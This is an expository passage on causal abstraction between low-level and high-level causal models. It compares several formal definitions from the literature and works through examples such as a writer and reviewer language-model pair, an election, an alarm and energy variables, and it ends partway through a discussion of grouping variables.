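# Exact, approximate and probabilistic causal abstraction between models

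## What it means for one causal model to abstract another

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, a detailed one called the low-level model and a simpler one called the high-level model. It holds when the high-level model correctly predicts both what a passive observer would see and what happens when somebody intervenes. For example, a physicist can model a gas by its individual molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a political scientist can model every voter or only a few blocs. For causal abstraction to hold, the temperature and pressure model must be right about the effect of heating the gas, and the bloc model must be right about the effect of airing an advertisement.

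A summary variable can look sensible and still fail as an abstraction. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total blood cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. They ran experiments with diets that raised or lowered it, and some found that more cholesterol led to more disease, while others found that it led to less. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can increase the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on disease, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect.

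Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, list three areas where the same problem arises: causal inference where the data sit at a different level from the question, the interpretation of neural networks, and the training of AI systems that learn causal variables from raw data. For neural networks, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose the theory as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's workings as an algorithm that people can follow. Networks are much easier to study as low-level systems than brains or economies because researchers can read and set every internal value. Lorenz and Tull report that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several closely related definitions of abstraction suits which situation.

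### A writer and a reviewer

A small example shows most of the difficulties. One language model, the writer, answers a question, and a second, the reviewer, reads the answer and accepts or rejects it. The writer's text W takes one of three values: w1 is a correct answer with working, w2 is a correct answer without working, and w3 is a wrong answer. The high-level model leaves out the working and keeps only C, whether the answer is correct or wrong, and V, the reviewer's verdict. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

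| Variable | Low-level model | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Question X | easy 0.5, hard 0.5 | easy 0.5, hard 0.5 |
| Answer, after an easy question | w1 0.9, w3 0.1 | correct 0.9, wrong 0.1 |
| Answer, after a hard question | w2 0.6, w3 0.4 | correct 0.6, wrong 0.4 |
| Probability that V is "accept" | 0.9 after w1, 0.7 after w2, 0.2 after w3 | 0.8 after correct, 0.2 after wrong |

So the writer shows its working on easy questions and never on hard ones, and the reviewer likes to see working.

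### Models, contexts and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and rules. Each endogenous variable has a rule that gives its value, or the distribution of its value, from its direct causes. For instance, the reviewer's rule takes only the text as input, so the question affects the verdict only through the text. Exogenous variables have no rules because their values come from outside the model. X is exogenous in both models here, and the endogenous variables are W and V at the low level and C and V at the high level. A context is one full setting of the exogenous variables, such as "the question is hard".

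In a deterministic causal model, every rule is a function, so the context determines everything else. A language model that samples its text fits this description if its random seed is included among the exogenous variables. Suppose the writer's seed is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and an easy question gives w1 when the seed is below 0.9 and w3 otherwise. The reviewer has a seed that works the same way. A context then consists of a question and two seeds, which together determine both the text and the verdict. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines a probabilistic causal model as a deterministic one plus a probability distribution over its contexts. In the example, that distribution consists of the even split between easy and hard questions together with the two uniform seeds.

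The other way to handle randomness is to leave the seeds out and let the rules themselves be random. A rule of this sort is a kernel: it assigns a probability distribution over outputs to each input. In the finite case, which Lorenz and Tull use, a kernel f is a table of numbers f(y | x) between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 over y for every x. The writer is a kernel from questions to texts, and "after a hard question, w2 with 0.6 and w3 with 0.4" is one row of it. Two kernels in sequence make a third by summing over whatever lies between them:

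$$(g \circ f)(z \mid x) = \sum_y g(z \mid y)\, f(y \mid x).$$

In the low-level model, the reviewer therefore accepts the answer to an easy question with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the answer to a hard question with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Most of the literature derives such probabilities from functions and seeds, but *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) treats probabilities and kernels as the basic objects. Different arrangements of the seeds can produce the same kernel, so a model with explicit seeds contains information that a kernel model lacks.

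An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves all other rules as they are. For example, setting W to w2, written W ← w2, replaces the writer's rule, so the reviewer receives a correct answer with no working shown, whatever the writer produced, and still follows the same rule. Many definitions attach to each model a list of allowed interventions, the ones that somebody can carry out or cares about. If an operator can swap the text but not change the reviewer, the list is W ← w1, W ← w2, W ← w3 and the empty intervention, which changes nothing. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The occupant can unscrew the bulbs but has no access to the switch, so the list contains "bulb 1 off", "bulb 2 off", both together and the empty intervention, but nothing that turns a bulb on.

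Two more tools connect the levels. The map from low-level states to high-level states has the name tau (τ). In the example it sends w1 and w2 to "correct", sends w3 to "wrong", and leaves the verdict alone. Once tau is in place, any distribution over low-level states can be carried up to the high level, by giving each high-level state the total probability of the low-level states that tau sends to it:

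$$\tau(P)(h) = P(\{\, l : \tau(l) = h \,\}).$$

Textbooks call the result the pushforward. After an easy question, the writer's texts have probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which give probabilities of 0.9 for "correct" and 0.1 for "wrong" in the high-level model. These form the model's first row, and hard questions give the second row in the same way.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

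$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The verdict after w1 and the verdict after w2 are 0.2 apart, since the reviewer accepts with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.7 in the other. The distributions of the writer's texts after easy and after hard questions are 0.9 apart, because the event that separates them best, "the text is w1", has probability 0.9 under one and 0 under the other. When tau maps these two distributions to the high level, they are only 0.3 apart (0.9 against 0.6 for "correct"). Mapping two distributions to the high level can never move them further apart, because every high-level event is also an event at the low level.

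### Two routes from a low-level intervention

All the definitions of causal abstraction rest on one test. Take an allowed low-level intervention. There are two ways to get from it to a prediction about high-level variables. Someone can carry out the intervention in the low-level model, see what distribution results, and carry that up through tau. Or they can first translate the intervention into a high-level one and run the high-level model. The map that does the translating has the name omega (ω). The high-level model passes if both routes end at the same distribution:

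$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

The left side is the low-level distribution under intervention i, mapped to the high level, and the right side is the high-level distribution under the translated intervention.

Under the intervention W ← w3, the reviewer in the low-level model gets a wrong answer and accepts it with probability 0.2. Mapping this result to the high-level variables gives a distribution with 0.2 on "wrong, accept" and 0.8 on "wrong, reject". Omega maps the intervention itself to C ← wrong, and in the high-level model the probability of accepting a wrong answer is also 0.2. The two distributions are identical, so this intervention is consistent with the abstraction.

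The interventions W ← w1 and W ← w2, however, can't both be matched by the high-level model. Omega maps both to C ← correct because tau doesn't distinguish the two texts, but the reviewer accepts one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7. The high-level model has only one acceptance probability for a correct answer, and the 0.8 in the table is the midpoint. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the general point that if two low-level settings map to the same high-level value but behave differently, the high-level model cannot be consistent with both. The cholesterol example has the same problem, with LDL in place of the working.

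For deterministic models, the comparison can be made in each context separately. The context is then part of the input, so a third map must carry low-level contexts to high-level ones, and the two routes must lead to the same state in every context. The underlying idea is the same. In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro (2022) reviews the main proposals and finds it in all of them. Lorenz and Tull call their version of the equation the fundamental rule of abstraction. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) writes it as τ(M_L(Q)) = M_H(τ(Q)), where Q is any causal question answerable in the low-level model M_L.

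Some authors use "abstraction" for the map alone. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), for example, works with "α-abstractions", which can be any mapping that covers the high-level model. It measures separately how far the two routes diverge. An abstraction in this sense need not get interventions right.

### How the idea developed

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this form of the test and called a pair of models that passes it an exact transformation. Their definition adds two conditions on omega. It must reach every high-level intervention, so that each one corresponds to something a person could do to the real system. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another, as removing both bulbs extends removing the first, their translations must be related in the same way. They show that without the second condition, an untouched low-level system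 could correspond to a high-level model under intervention. They also prove that several familiar simplifications are exact under suitable conditions, including dropping variables that no allowed intervention touches, averaging groups of variables in a linear model, and replacing a process that unfolds over time with its equilibrium.

Beckers and Halpern accepted the test but thought it was too permissive. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other because only the empty intervention is allowed and all the probability in each model is on one context. They attributed the problem to convenient probability distributions and to the modeller's freedom to choose omega independently of tau, and they proposed a sequence of stricter definitions.

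In their example of a case that works, an election has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements, which affect everyone within a group alike. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, the number of votes from each group and the winner. It meets the definition as long as interventions can change only the advertisements. If an intervention can also set voter 3's vote to "yes", it is unclear how omega should map it, because the high-level model has a total for voter 3's group but no variable for voter 3.

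Real abstractions are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which is slightly wrong about every real gas but still very useful. Its main example is El Niño. Earlier researchers had reduced grids of wind speeds and sea surface temperatures over the equatorial Pacific to a high-level model with one wind variable and one temperature variable. The model was informative, but its predictions only approximated the outcomes. Rubenstein and colleagues had earlier suggested relaxing the requirement of equality, and this paper does so. It compares the outcome of intervening on the low-level model and then abstracting with the outcome of making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. For deterministic models, the approximation error is the largest distance between these outcomes over all allowed interventions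 and contexts. If it is zero, the abstraction is exact. The extension to probabilistic models averages the distance over contexts but still takes the maximum over interventions.

Both lines of work are still in use. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) starts from the 2017 definition. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) objects that exact transformation is all or nothing, and adapts the 2019 proposal to get a graded version. Geiger and colleagues generalised the theory to a wider class of interventions for use on neural networks, but left probability out because the networks they study are deterministic. That is reasonable for a network's internal activations but less helpful for the writer, whose output is a random sample.

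### What a claim of abstraction has to specify

The claim that a high-level model abstracts a low-level one is incomplete without at least a list of allowed interventions, and the choice of list can decide whether the claim is true. For example, the high-level model of the writer and reviewer is perfect if W ← w3 is the only allowed intervention. Sources disagree about whether a short list is legitimate. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* treats a short list as a strength, because an audit usually concerns a restricted set of causal questions, and a model that answers only those is good enough and takes few resources to reuse. A post on the forum LessWrong about a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability takes the opposite view. It describes a simple model that matches a detailed one on the inputs (0,0)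 and (1,1) but makes a wrong prediction on (1,0). The post's author thinks a match that is valid only on the narrower range is not enough, because interpretability researchers want to know how an algorithm works, and perhaps to predict its behaviour from that. Each position seems right for its own purpose, since a short list is enough for an auditor with a fixed set of questions but not for someone who means to rely on the explanation in new situations.

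The maps, tau and omega, need the same care. If tau kept w1 and w2 apart, the conflict over the reviewer would disappear, but the high-level model would have as many kinds of answer as the low-level one. Depending on the definition, omega is either chosen separately or determined by tau. Tau also often ignores some low-level variables, as when an explanation of a neural network mentions only a few of its thousands of components. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that calling the ignored variables irrelevant is a strong empirical claim that needs its own test.

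An abstraction claim also has to specify how closely the two routes must agree. They might have to agree in every context, only in distribution, or only to within some tolerance, which can apply to the worst intervention or to the average one. Méloux and colleagues define the error as a distance between the ends of the two routes but don't specify which distance to use. They find no consensus on how to measure whether a high-level explanation is valid. In the writer and reviewer example, whether 0.8 is close enough to 0.9 and 0.7 depends on what someone plans to do with the verdicts.

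Finally, few people abstract a large system in one step. They may work in stages, from the texts to C and then from C to something coarser, and Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations can be chained this way. Or they may divide the system into components and abstract each one separately. Here the writer's half fits exactly, because the high-level probabilities of a correct answer are taken directly from the low-level model, but the reviewer's half does not. How much the reviewer's misfit affects the final verdict depends on how often the writer produces w1 and w2, which someone who has studied only the reviewer won't know.

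## Choosing an exact definition

Beckers and Halpern arranged the exact definitions from loosest to strictest: exact transformation, uniform transformation, tau-abstraction and strong tau-abstraction. They argued for the stricter ones by giving small pairs of models that satisfy a looser definition, even though nobody would call one model an abstraction of the other. The pairs are artificial, but the same faults occur in ordinary claims, including claims about the writer and reviewer.

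### Exact transformation

Exact transformation is the original form of the two-route test, for models that each have a fixed distribution over contexts. The modeller can choose any omega that passes the test, as long as it reaches every allowed high-level intervention and preserves order. Lorenz and Tull call exact transformation perhaps the first and weakest notion of abstraction in the literature.

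Suppose the list for the writer and reviewer contains only the empty intervention and W ← w3. The high-level model then fails narrowly. Under the empty intervention, the low-level system produces a correct answer that the reviewer accepts with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.615, while the high-level model gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Changing the high-level acceptance probability for correct answers from 0.8 to 0.82 removes the discrepancy, and the pair passes. But 0.82 is right only for an even mix of easy and hard questions. If four questions in five were easy, it would have to be 0.87.

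The order condition matters even when omega sends the empty intervention to itself. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example in which X1 is always 1, X2 is random, and tau keeps only their sum. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both variables to 0 makes it 0. All the distributions match if omega maps these interventions to "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0". But at the low level, someone who has fixed X2 can then fix X1 as well, while at the high level, nobody can set the sum to 0 while holding it at 1. The two models therefore differ in which interventions a person can combine.

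The same paper gives a quick check for whether an intervention belongs on the list. Every high-level intervention except the empty one makes at least one high-level variable constant, so a low-level intervention that leaves every high-level variable random can correspond only to the empty intervention.

Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models can be any two deterministic models, such as the writer-and-reviewer model and a model of the weather. Suppose each model has one context with probability 1 and allows only the empty intervention. Let a be the resulting state of the writer-and-reviewer model and b that of the weather model, and let tau map every state of the first model to b. Running the first model and then applying tau gives b with probability 1, as does running the weather model, so the weather model is an exact transformation of the writer-and-reviewer model. Similarly, a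 map that sends every weather state to a makes the writer-and-reviewer model an exact transformation of the weather model.

A longer list of interventions doesn't always help. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes an alarm that should ring when there is an earthquake (E) or smoke (S), each with probability one half. A fair coin decides whether the alarm does the opposite of what it should. The high-level model replaces E and S with one variable D, for "disaster", which is 1 if either is present. Because of the coin, the alarm rings half the time whatever the values of E and S. A high-level model in which disasters have no influence on the alarm is therefore an exact transformation, even when the list includes E ← 1, S ← 1, every joint setting of E and S, and interventions on the alarm itself.

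If the list contains only the empty intervention, many choices of tau pass. The low-level model has eight equally likely states, and the four high-level states need probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so 1,120 different taus send the right number of states to each one. In one of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, the high-level "alarm" is actually the low-level smoke variable. They conclude that with few allowed interventions, exact transformation is often too weak to define abstraction in any intuitive sense.

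### Uniform transformation

Beckers and Halpern's first repair is to stop anyone from relying on a convenient distribution. Write I_L and I_H for the lists of allowed interventions at the low and high level. With tau and omega fixed, the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level model if

$$\text{for every } P_L \text{ there is a } P_H \text{ such that } \tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \text{ for every } i \in \mathcal{I}_L.$$

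The alarm model without the causal link fails this test. Under the distribution in which the coin never reverses the alarm, the low-level alarm rings exactly when there is a disaster. The high-level alarm must have the same probability of ringing under D ← 0 and D ← 1, so no choice of P_H can match. A high-level model that keeps the link and the coin still passes.

Nobody has to check every distribution one by one. Write M(u, i) for the state that a deterministic model reaches in context u under intervention i. Beckers and Halpern prove that a uniform transformation exists exactly when there is a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts with

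$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big) \quad \text{for every context } u \text{ and every } i \in \mathcal{I}_L.$$

To get from the distributions to the map, we put all the low-level probability on one context u. Each intervention then leads to a single low-level state, so the matching high-level distribution must put all its probability on the high-level state that τ maps it to. For each intervention, the high-level contexts that produce that high-level state therefore have total probability 1. If the set of interventions is countable, the contexts that produce the correct state for every intervention also have total probability 1, so at least one exists, and τ_U can send u to it. Conversely, given τ_U, we carry P_L through it to obtain P_H, and the distributions agree because the states agree in every context.

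So a single context is enough to refute a claim. In the writer and reviewer example, the high-level model fails if W ← w1 and W ← w2 are both on the list. In any context where the reviewer's seed is 0.8, the reviewer accepts w1, because 0.8 is below 0.9, and rejects w2, because 0.8 is above 0.7. Both interventions translate to C ← correct, but no high-level context gives two different verdicts under the same intervention.

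With only the empty intervention and W ← w3 on the list, it passes, and it would pass with any acceptance probability for correct answers strictly between 0.2 and 1. This is surprising for a supposedly stricter definition. It happens because uniform transformation relates deterministic models and leaves P_H open, including the distribution of the high-level reviewer's seed, so an uneven seed can offset a wrong threshold in the rule. To make the figure of 0.82 part of the claim, one must also require that the high-level model's stated distribution is the one that τ_U produces from P_L.

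Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models satisfies the uniform definition with the tau given in their example, although they say it fails. Tau maps every low-level distribution to "b with probability 1", and the high-level model can match that by putting all its probability on one context. Excluding the pair requires a condition on tau, which the next definition adds.

Two of their other examples do pass the uniform definition, as intended. In the first, both models have two binary variables. X2 copies X1 in one model, and the two variables are independent in the other. The allowed interventions on the copying model are X1 ← 0 and X1 ← 1. Those on the independent model set both variables to 0 or both to 1. Tau changes nothing, and omega pairs X1 ← 0 with "set both to 0" and X1 ← 1 with "set both to 1". Under every allowed intervention both models end with two equal values, so each is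 a uniform transformation of the other, although X1 affects X2 in only one of them. Neither list of allowed interventions contains the empty intervention. Adding it would stop the copying model from describing the independent one, which can reach the state (0, 1) without intervention, but the independent model would still describe the copying one.

The other example adds a high-level variable that has no basis at the low level. It takes any model and makes a second one by adding a binary variable X* that influences every other variable. The second model behaves like the original when X* is 1 and can behave in any way when X* is 0. Tau maps each original state to the same state with X* = 1 added. The second model is a uniform transformation of the original, because P_H can give X* = 0 a probability of zero. In the writer and reviewer example, someone could add a high-level variable for the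 language of the answer, which is always English in practice, and invent any rule for how the reviewer treats French. Zennaro points out that some authors accept high-level variables without a low-level explanation, and that this may suit abstractions that work as embeddings. Such variables seem to have no use in a claim that one model summarizes another.

The meaning of "exact transformation" has also changed. In Lorenz and Tull's version, tau must cover all high-level values, a second map carries inputs to inputs, and the two routes must agree for every input. If the exogenous variables count as inputs, the models must match context by context, which is much closer to the uniform definition than to the 2017 one. Readers of recent papers should check which definition the term refers to.

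### Tau-abstraction

In the pair with copying and independent variables, the two models' states are the same under tau, but omega pairs interventions that are plainly different. Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving omega from tau instead of letting the modeller choose it.

To translate a low-level intervention, list all the low-level states that are compatible with it and apply tau to each. Then see whether the resulting set consists of exactly the high-level states that are compatible with some high-level intervention. If so, that intervention is the translation. If not, the low-level intervention has no translation and can't be on the list. With Rst(x) for the set of states in which the chosen variables have the values x, the rule is

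$$\omega_\tau(X \leftarrow x) = (Y \leftarrow y) \quad \text{if} \quad \tau\big(\mathrm{Rst}(x)\big) = \mathrm{Rst}(y).$$

At most one such Y ← y exists. John Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, explains that the equality requires every low-level state the intervention permits to map to a permitted high-level state, and every permitted high-level state to come from at least one permitted low-level state.

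The table applies the rule to the writer and reviewer, to the election with 99 voters in three groups, and to the alarm.

| Low-level intervention | High-level states that tau can produce | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| W ← w2 | "correct", with either verdict | C ← correct |
| V ← accept | "accept", with a correct or a wrong answer | V ← accept |
| Empty | all | empty |
| All 33 votes in one group, 20 of them "yes" | group total 20, everything else free | group total ← 20 |
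| Voter 3 ← "yes" | total of voter 3's group from 1 to 33, everything else free | none |
| E ← 1 | disaster, alarm ringing or silent | D ← 1 |
| E ← 0 | all | empty |

The election example shows that the rule can add interventions to a list or remove them. The original example allowed interventions only on the advertisements, but fixing a whole group's votes also has a clear translation, so the rule allows it. Fixing only voter 3's vote rules out a total of 0 and nothing else. No high-level intervention does that, so the rule excludes it.

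The intervention E ← 0 prevents an earthquake but leaves smoke possible, so every high-level state remains possible and the rule translates the intervention as doing nothing. However, in a context with an earthquake and no smoke, E ← 0 changes D from 1 to 0. Xia and Bareinboim leave E ← 0 off their list because its translation is ambiguous. Under this rule it has a translation, but it must still stay off the list because that translation gives a wrong prediction.

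The high-level model, with its list I_H, is a tau-abstraction of the low-level model, with its list I_L, if three conditions hold:

- Tau is surjective, which means that every high-level state comes from at least one low-level state.
- A surjective map τ_U between contexts satisfies the context-by-context equation above, with ω_τ as the omega.
- I_H consists of exactly the translations of the interventions in I_L.

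Every tau-abstraction is also a uniform transformation. A claim of tau-abstraction doesn't involve a separate omega or a distribution, so a mismatch is harder to hide. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) gives the same reason for fixing omega this way.

The three conditions rule out the earlier counterexamples. When tau changes nothing, ω_τ changes nothing either, so X1 ← 0 can't translate to "set both to 0", and the copying and independent models no longer match. The invented variable X* fails because tau never produces a state with X* = 0. The writer and reviewer fail as a description of the weather because a tau that sends everything to one state never produces the others. Xia and Bareinboim write that surjectivity adds no mathematical benefit and that they require it because an abstraction should be simpler than what it abstracts. The last two counterexamples suggest that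 surjectivity does more than that, and it also guarantees that the empty intervention translates to the empty intervention.

Requiring contexts to match can be too strict. Xia and Bareinboim build another high-level model of the alarm with two independent coins, one that decides whether the alarm rings if there is a disaster and one that decides if there isn't. This model is right about every intervention, since the alarm rings half the time in all cases. It is wrong about some counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a particular case. If the alarm rang during a fire, then in the low-level model it would certainly have been silent without the fire, but the two-coin model puts the chance of ringing at one half. The two-coin model isn't a tau-abstraction, because when both coins come up "ring" the alarm rings with or without a disaster, and no low-level context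 behaves like that. Xia and Bareinboim think rejecting the model is premature if its user cares only about interventions.

That defence is reasonable, but it also applies to the alarm model without a causal link, which they had used as an objection to exact transformation. The two models give the same distribution under every high-level intervention. Someone who needs only those distributions has no reason to accept only one of the models, and someone who needs to explain individual cases should reject both.

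Wentworth had thought about abstraction using a different example, a fluid model that summarizes many colliding particles. In a later comment on the review, Wentworth reports that the fluid model is not a tau-abstraction of the particle model, and that the definition therefore applies much more narrowly than it first seemed.

### Strong tau-abstraction

A model can still qualify as a tau-abstraction just because its list of allowed interventions is short. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, X1 copies X2 in another, and tau is the identity map. If both lists contain only the empty intervention, each model is a tau-abstraction of the other, since both always end with two equal values. The definition allows this even though the causal directions are opposite, because neither list includes an intervention that sets X1 or X2.

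Strong tau-abstraction removes the choice of list. Let I_L^τ contain every low-level intervention that has a translation, and let I_H^τ contain all the translations. The high-level model is a strong tau-abstraction if

$$\mathcal{I}_H^\tau = \text{all high-level interventions}$$

and the model is a tau-abstraction with these two lists. So every high-level intervention must be available from below, and the match must hold for every low-level intervention that can be translated. The reversed pair fails as soon as X1 ← 0 is on the list, because X2 follows X1 in one model and ignores it in the other. The writer and reviewer fail too. W ← w1 and W ← w2 both have translations, so both are on the list, and nobody can remove them. (Lorenz and Tull's similar term, "strong causal abstraction", also requires every high-level intervention that sets variables to values, but it leaves omega to the modeller.)

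Beckers and Halpern give three examples of abstractions that look useful and aren't strong. The first concerns an object with velocity v, height h and mass m, each with its own exogenous cause. The high-level model has only kinetic energy K and potential energy P, so

$$\tau(v, h, m) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2,\; 9.81\, m h\right).$$

Setting the mass to any positive value leaves every combination of energies possible, given suitable velocities and heights, so it translates to the empty intervention. But in the context where all three variables equal 1, the object has energies of 0.5 and 9.81 without intervention, and 1 and 19.62 when its mass is set to 2. The high-level model would have to give both pairs of energies with no intervention. Allowing only the empty intervention and those that set velocity, height and mass together fixes this, and the result is an ordinary tau-abstraction.

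This example fails the strong definition only because the predictions don't match. Beckers and Halpern say it fails both parts of the definition, but every high-level intervention is available. Setting velocity and mass while leaving height free sets K alone, and setting height and mass sets P alone.

In the second example, some high-level interventions really are missing. An image has 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, and the high-level variables are the numbers of black pixels in the upper half (UH) and in the left half (LH). The halves share the upper-left quarter, which has 2,500 pixels. Suppose we set UH to 1,000 without setting LH. LH should then be free to take any value from 0 to 3,500. But setting UH means setting every pixel in the upper half, including the shared quarter, so only the 2,500 pixels in the lower left can still change LH, too few to cover the whole range. The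 two counts form a tau-abstraction if interventions set both halves completely. A single count of the black pixels in the two halves together would be a strong tau-abstraction, but it would no longer distinguish the halves.

The third example has three independent bits, X1, X2 and X3, and two high-level bits:

$$Y_1 = X_1 \text{ or } X_3, \qquad Y_2 = X_2 \text{ or } X_3.$$

In one example, two lamps each have their own switch, and a master switch turns both on. Every high-level intervention is available here. Turning the master switch off still allows any combination of lamps, so it translates to doing nothing. But if each of the three switches is on with independent probability 1/2, both lamps are dark with probability 1/8 without intervention and 1/4 when the master switch is held off. The high-level model can't match both probabilities, because it has only one distribution for the empty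 intervention. If the list of allowed low-level interventions contains only those that hold the master switch off, the model of two independent lamps is a tau-abstraction with every high-level intervention available. It correctly describes a room where the master switch is locked off.

### Leaving interventions off the list

Rubenstein and colleagues deliberately restrict which interventions are allowed. They say the transformations in their main examples would stop being exact if more interventions were allowed, so modellers should think carefully about which to include. One example replaces two groups of variables with their averages, in a linear model where a unit of any cause adds the same amount to the total effect. (LDL and HDL violate this condition, which is why their sum fails.) The allowed interventions set every variable in a group or none of them. If an intervention set only one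 variable in a group, the group's average would still vary, and no high-level intervention would correspond to that.

Xia and Bareinboim also accept that some interventions must be excluded. In their example, a law needs a "yes" from both branches of a government, and the high-level variable records whether both agreed. Setting one branch's vote to "yes" has no clear high-level meaning. They object when the list of allowed interventions is so short that little remains. Their own method avoids the problem by building tau from groups of variables, so the grouping determines the list.

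Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate the reasons for leaving out an intervention. Some interventions, such as setting voter 3's vote, have no translation into the high-level model. Beckers and colleagues present the lists of allowed interventions mainly as a way to exclude these, and nobody seems to object to this use. Other interventions are physically impossible or irrelevant to the people who will use the model. For example, an abstraction that uses temperature needn't handle a case raised by a commenter on Wentworth's review, in which half a room is frozen and the other half burned so that the average kinetic energy stays the same.

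The hard cases are interventions that somebody could carry out and translate, but whose effects the high-level model predicts wrongly. Beckers and Halpern leave out such interventions when they exclude changes of mass from the energy example. This looks like cheating, but they call the result sensible and useful. They conclude that weaker definitions suit some applications, and that finding out which will take more work.

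The energy model is acceptable because its restriction, that nobody changes the mass on its own, is easy to state and check. Restricting the writer and reviewer example in the same way would give a claim that holds as long as nobody replaces the writer's text with a chosen correct answer. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what happens when wrong answers reach the reviewer, but it doesn't help someone who plans to improve the writer and wants to predict how many more answers the reviewer will accept. Whoever makes the claim should therefore also give the reason for the restriction.

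All four definitions, as stated here, deal with interventions that set variables to fixed values. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* extends the framework to soft interventions, which change the rule that determines a variable's value without fixing the value itself. Giving the reviewer new instructions would be a soft intervention.

### Which definition to use

Tau-abstraction with an explicit list of interventions is a sensible starting point for most claims about a known system, because it leaves the modeller the fewest free choices of any definition that doesn't require every intervention to work. Constructive abstraction is stricter than anything in the table, and also requires each high-level variable to summarize its own group of low-level variables.

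| Definition | What it requires | What it rules out | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Equal distributions for every allowed intervention, with one given distribution over contexts at each level. The modeller chooses omega. | Wrong probabilities under any allowed intervention, such as 0.6 in place of 0.615 | The claim is about one fixed population and a substantial list of interventions, and only probabilities matter. |
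| Uniform transformation | A match for every low-level distribution over contexts, or equivalently a map between contexts. The modeller chooses omega. | Models that match only because of a convenient distribution, such as the alarm without a causal link | The mix of inputs may change, and there is an independent reason for the choice of omega. |
| Tau-abstraction | A match in every context, with surjective maps for states and contexts. Tau determines omega. | Arbitrary translations of interventions, and high-level states with no low-level counterpart | The claim must hold in individual cases, and some interventions have to stay off the list for a stated reason. |
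| Strong tau-abstraction | A tau-abstraction with the longest possible list, and with every high-level intervention available | Models that pass only because of a short list, such as the pair with reversed causation | People will use the high-level model for interventions that nobody has foreseen. |

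## Grouping low-level variables into high-level ones

Strong tau-abstraction puts no limit on how tau combines the low-level variables, so one high-level variable could depend on all of them at once. Constructive abstraction adds the requirement that each high-level variable summarizes its own separate group. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the kind that arises most often in practice, and it is also the easiest to set up:

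1. Divide the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, with a further group for any that are left over.
2. For each high-level variable Y_k, choose a map τ_k that turns the joint values of its group into a value of Y_k.
3. Drop the leftover variables. They still follow their rules at the low level, but the high-level model doesn't mention them.
4. Take every intervention that sets one or more whole groups, and check that both routes lead to the same result.

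With z_k for the values of group k, and z_{n+1} for the leftovers, tau is then

$$\tau(z_1, \dots, z_n, z_{n+1}) = \big(\tau_1(z_1), \dots, \tau_n(z_n)\big).$$

The same maps translate interventions, so setting group k to z_k becomes Y_k ← τ_k(z_k). Beckers and Halpern require each τ_k to be defined for every setting of its group. Geiger and colleagues let τ_k be undefined for some settings, which helps with neural networks, where many combinations of internal values never occur and have no obvious meaning.

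### Votes and averages

In the election with 99 voters, each advertisement is its own group, the votes form three groups of 33, and the overall total is the last group. The map for each group of votes adds them up, and the map for the overall total records whether it exceeds 49, which decides the winner.

Lorenz and Tull check that this is a constructive abstraction. If an intervention sets the first group's votes so that exactly 20 are "yes", there are 573,166,440 ways to choose the 20 voters, and all of them translate to "first group's total ← 20". In the low-level model, the other 66 people respond to the advertisements as before, and the proposal wins if more than 49 people support it. The high-level model adds 20 to the same totals for the other two groups and compares the sum with 49, so both models give the same result in every context. They agree because the votes in a group affect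 the result only through their sum.

The abstraction would fail if voter 3's vote counted twice. There would then be 100 votes, and the proposal would need 51. With 20 supporters in the first group and 30 in the others, it would get 51 votes if voter 3 were among the 20, and only 50 otherwise. The group totals would no longer determine whether the proposal passes. The modeller could fix this by counting voter 3 twice in the first group's total.

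Beckers and Halpern describe groups whose members all respond to the advertisements in the same way. Lorenz and Tull's version doesn't require this, because the high-level context still contains everything that determines how each of the 33 people would vote. Any division of the voters into three groups would pass the test, even a random one, so an exact match doesn't show that the groups are natural or informative. Grouping similar voters does, however, make a group's total easier to predict without information about individuals.

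The averaging example has n causes X_1, …, X_n and m effects Y_1, …, Y_m. Each cause has the value of its own exogenous variable, and the effects follow

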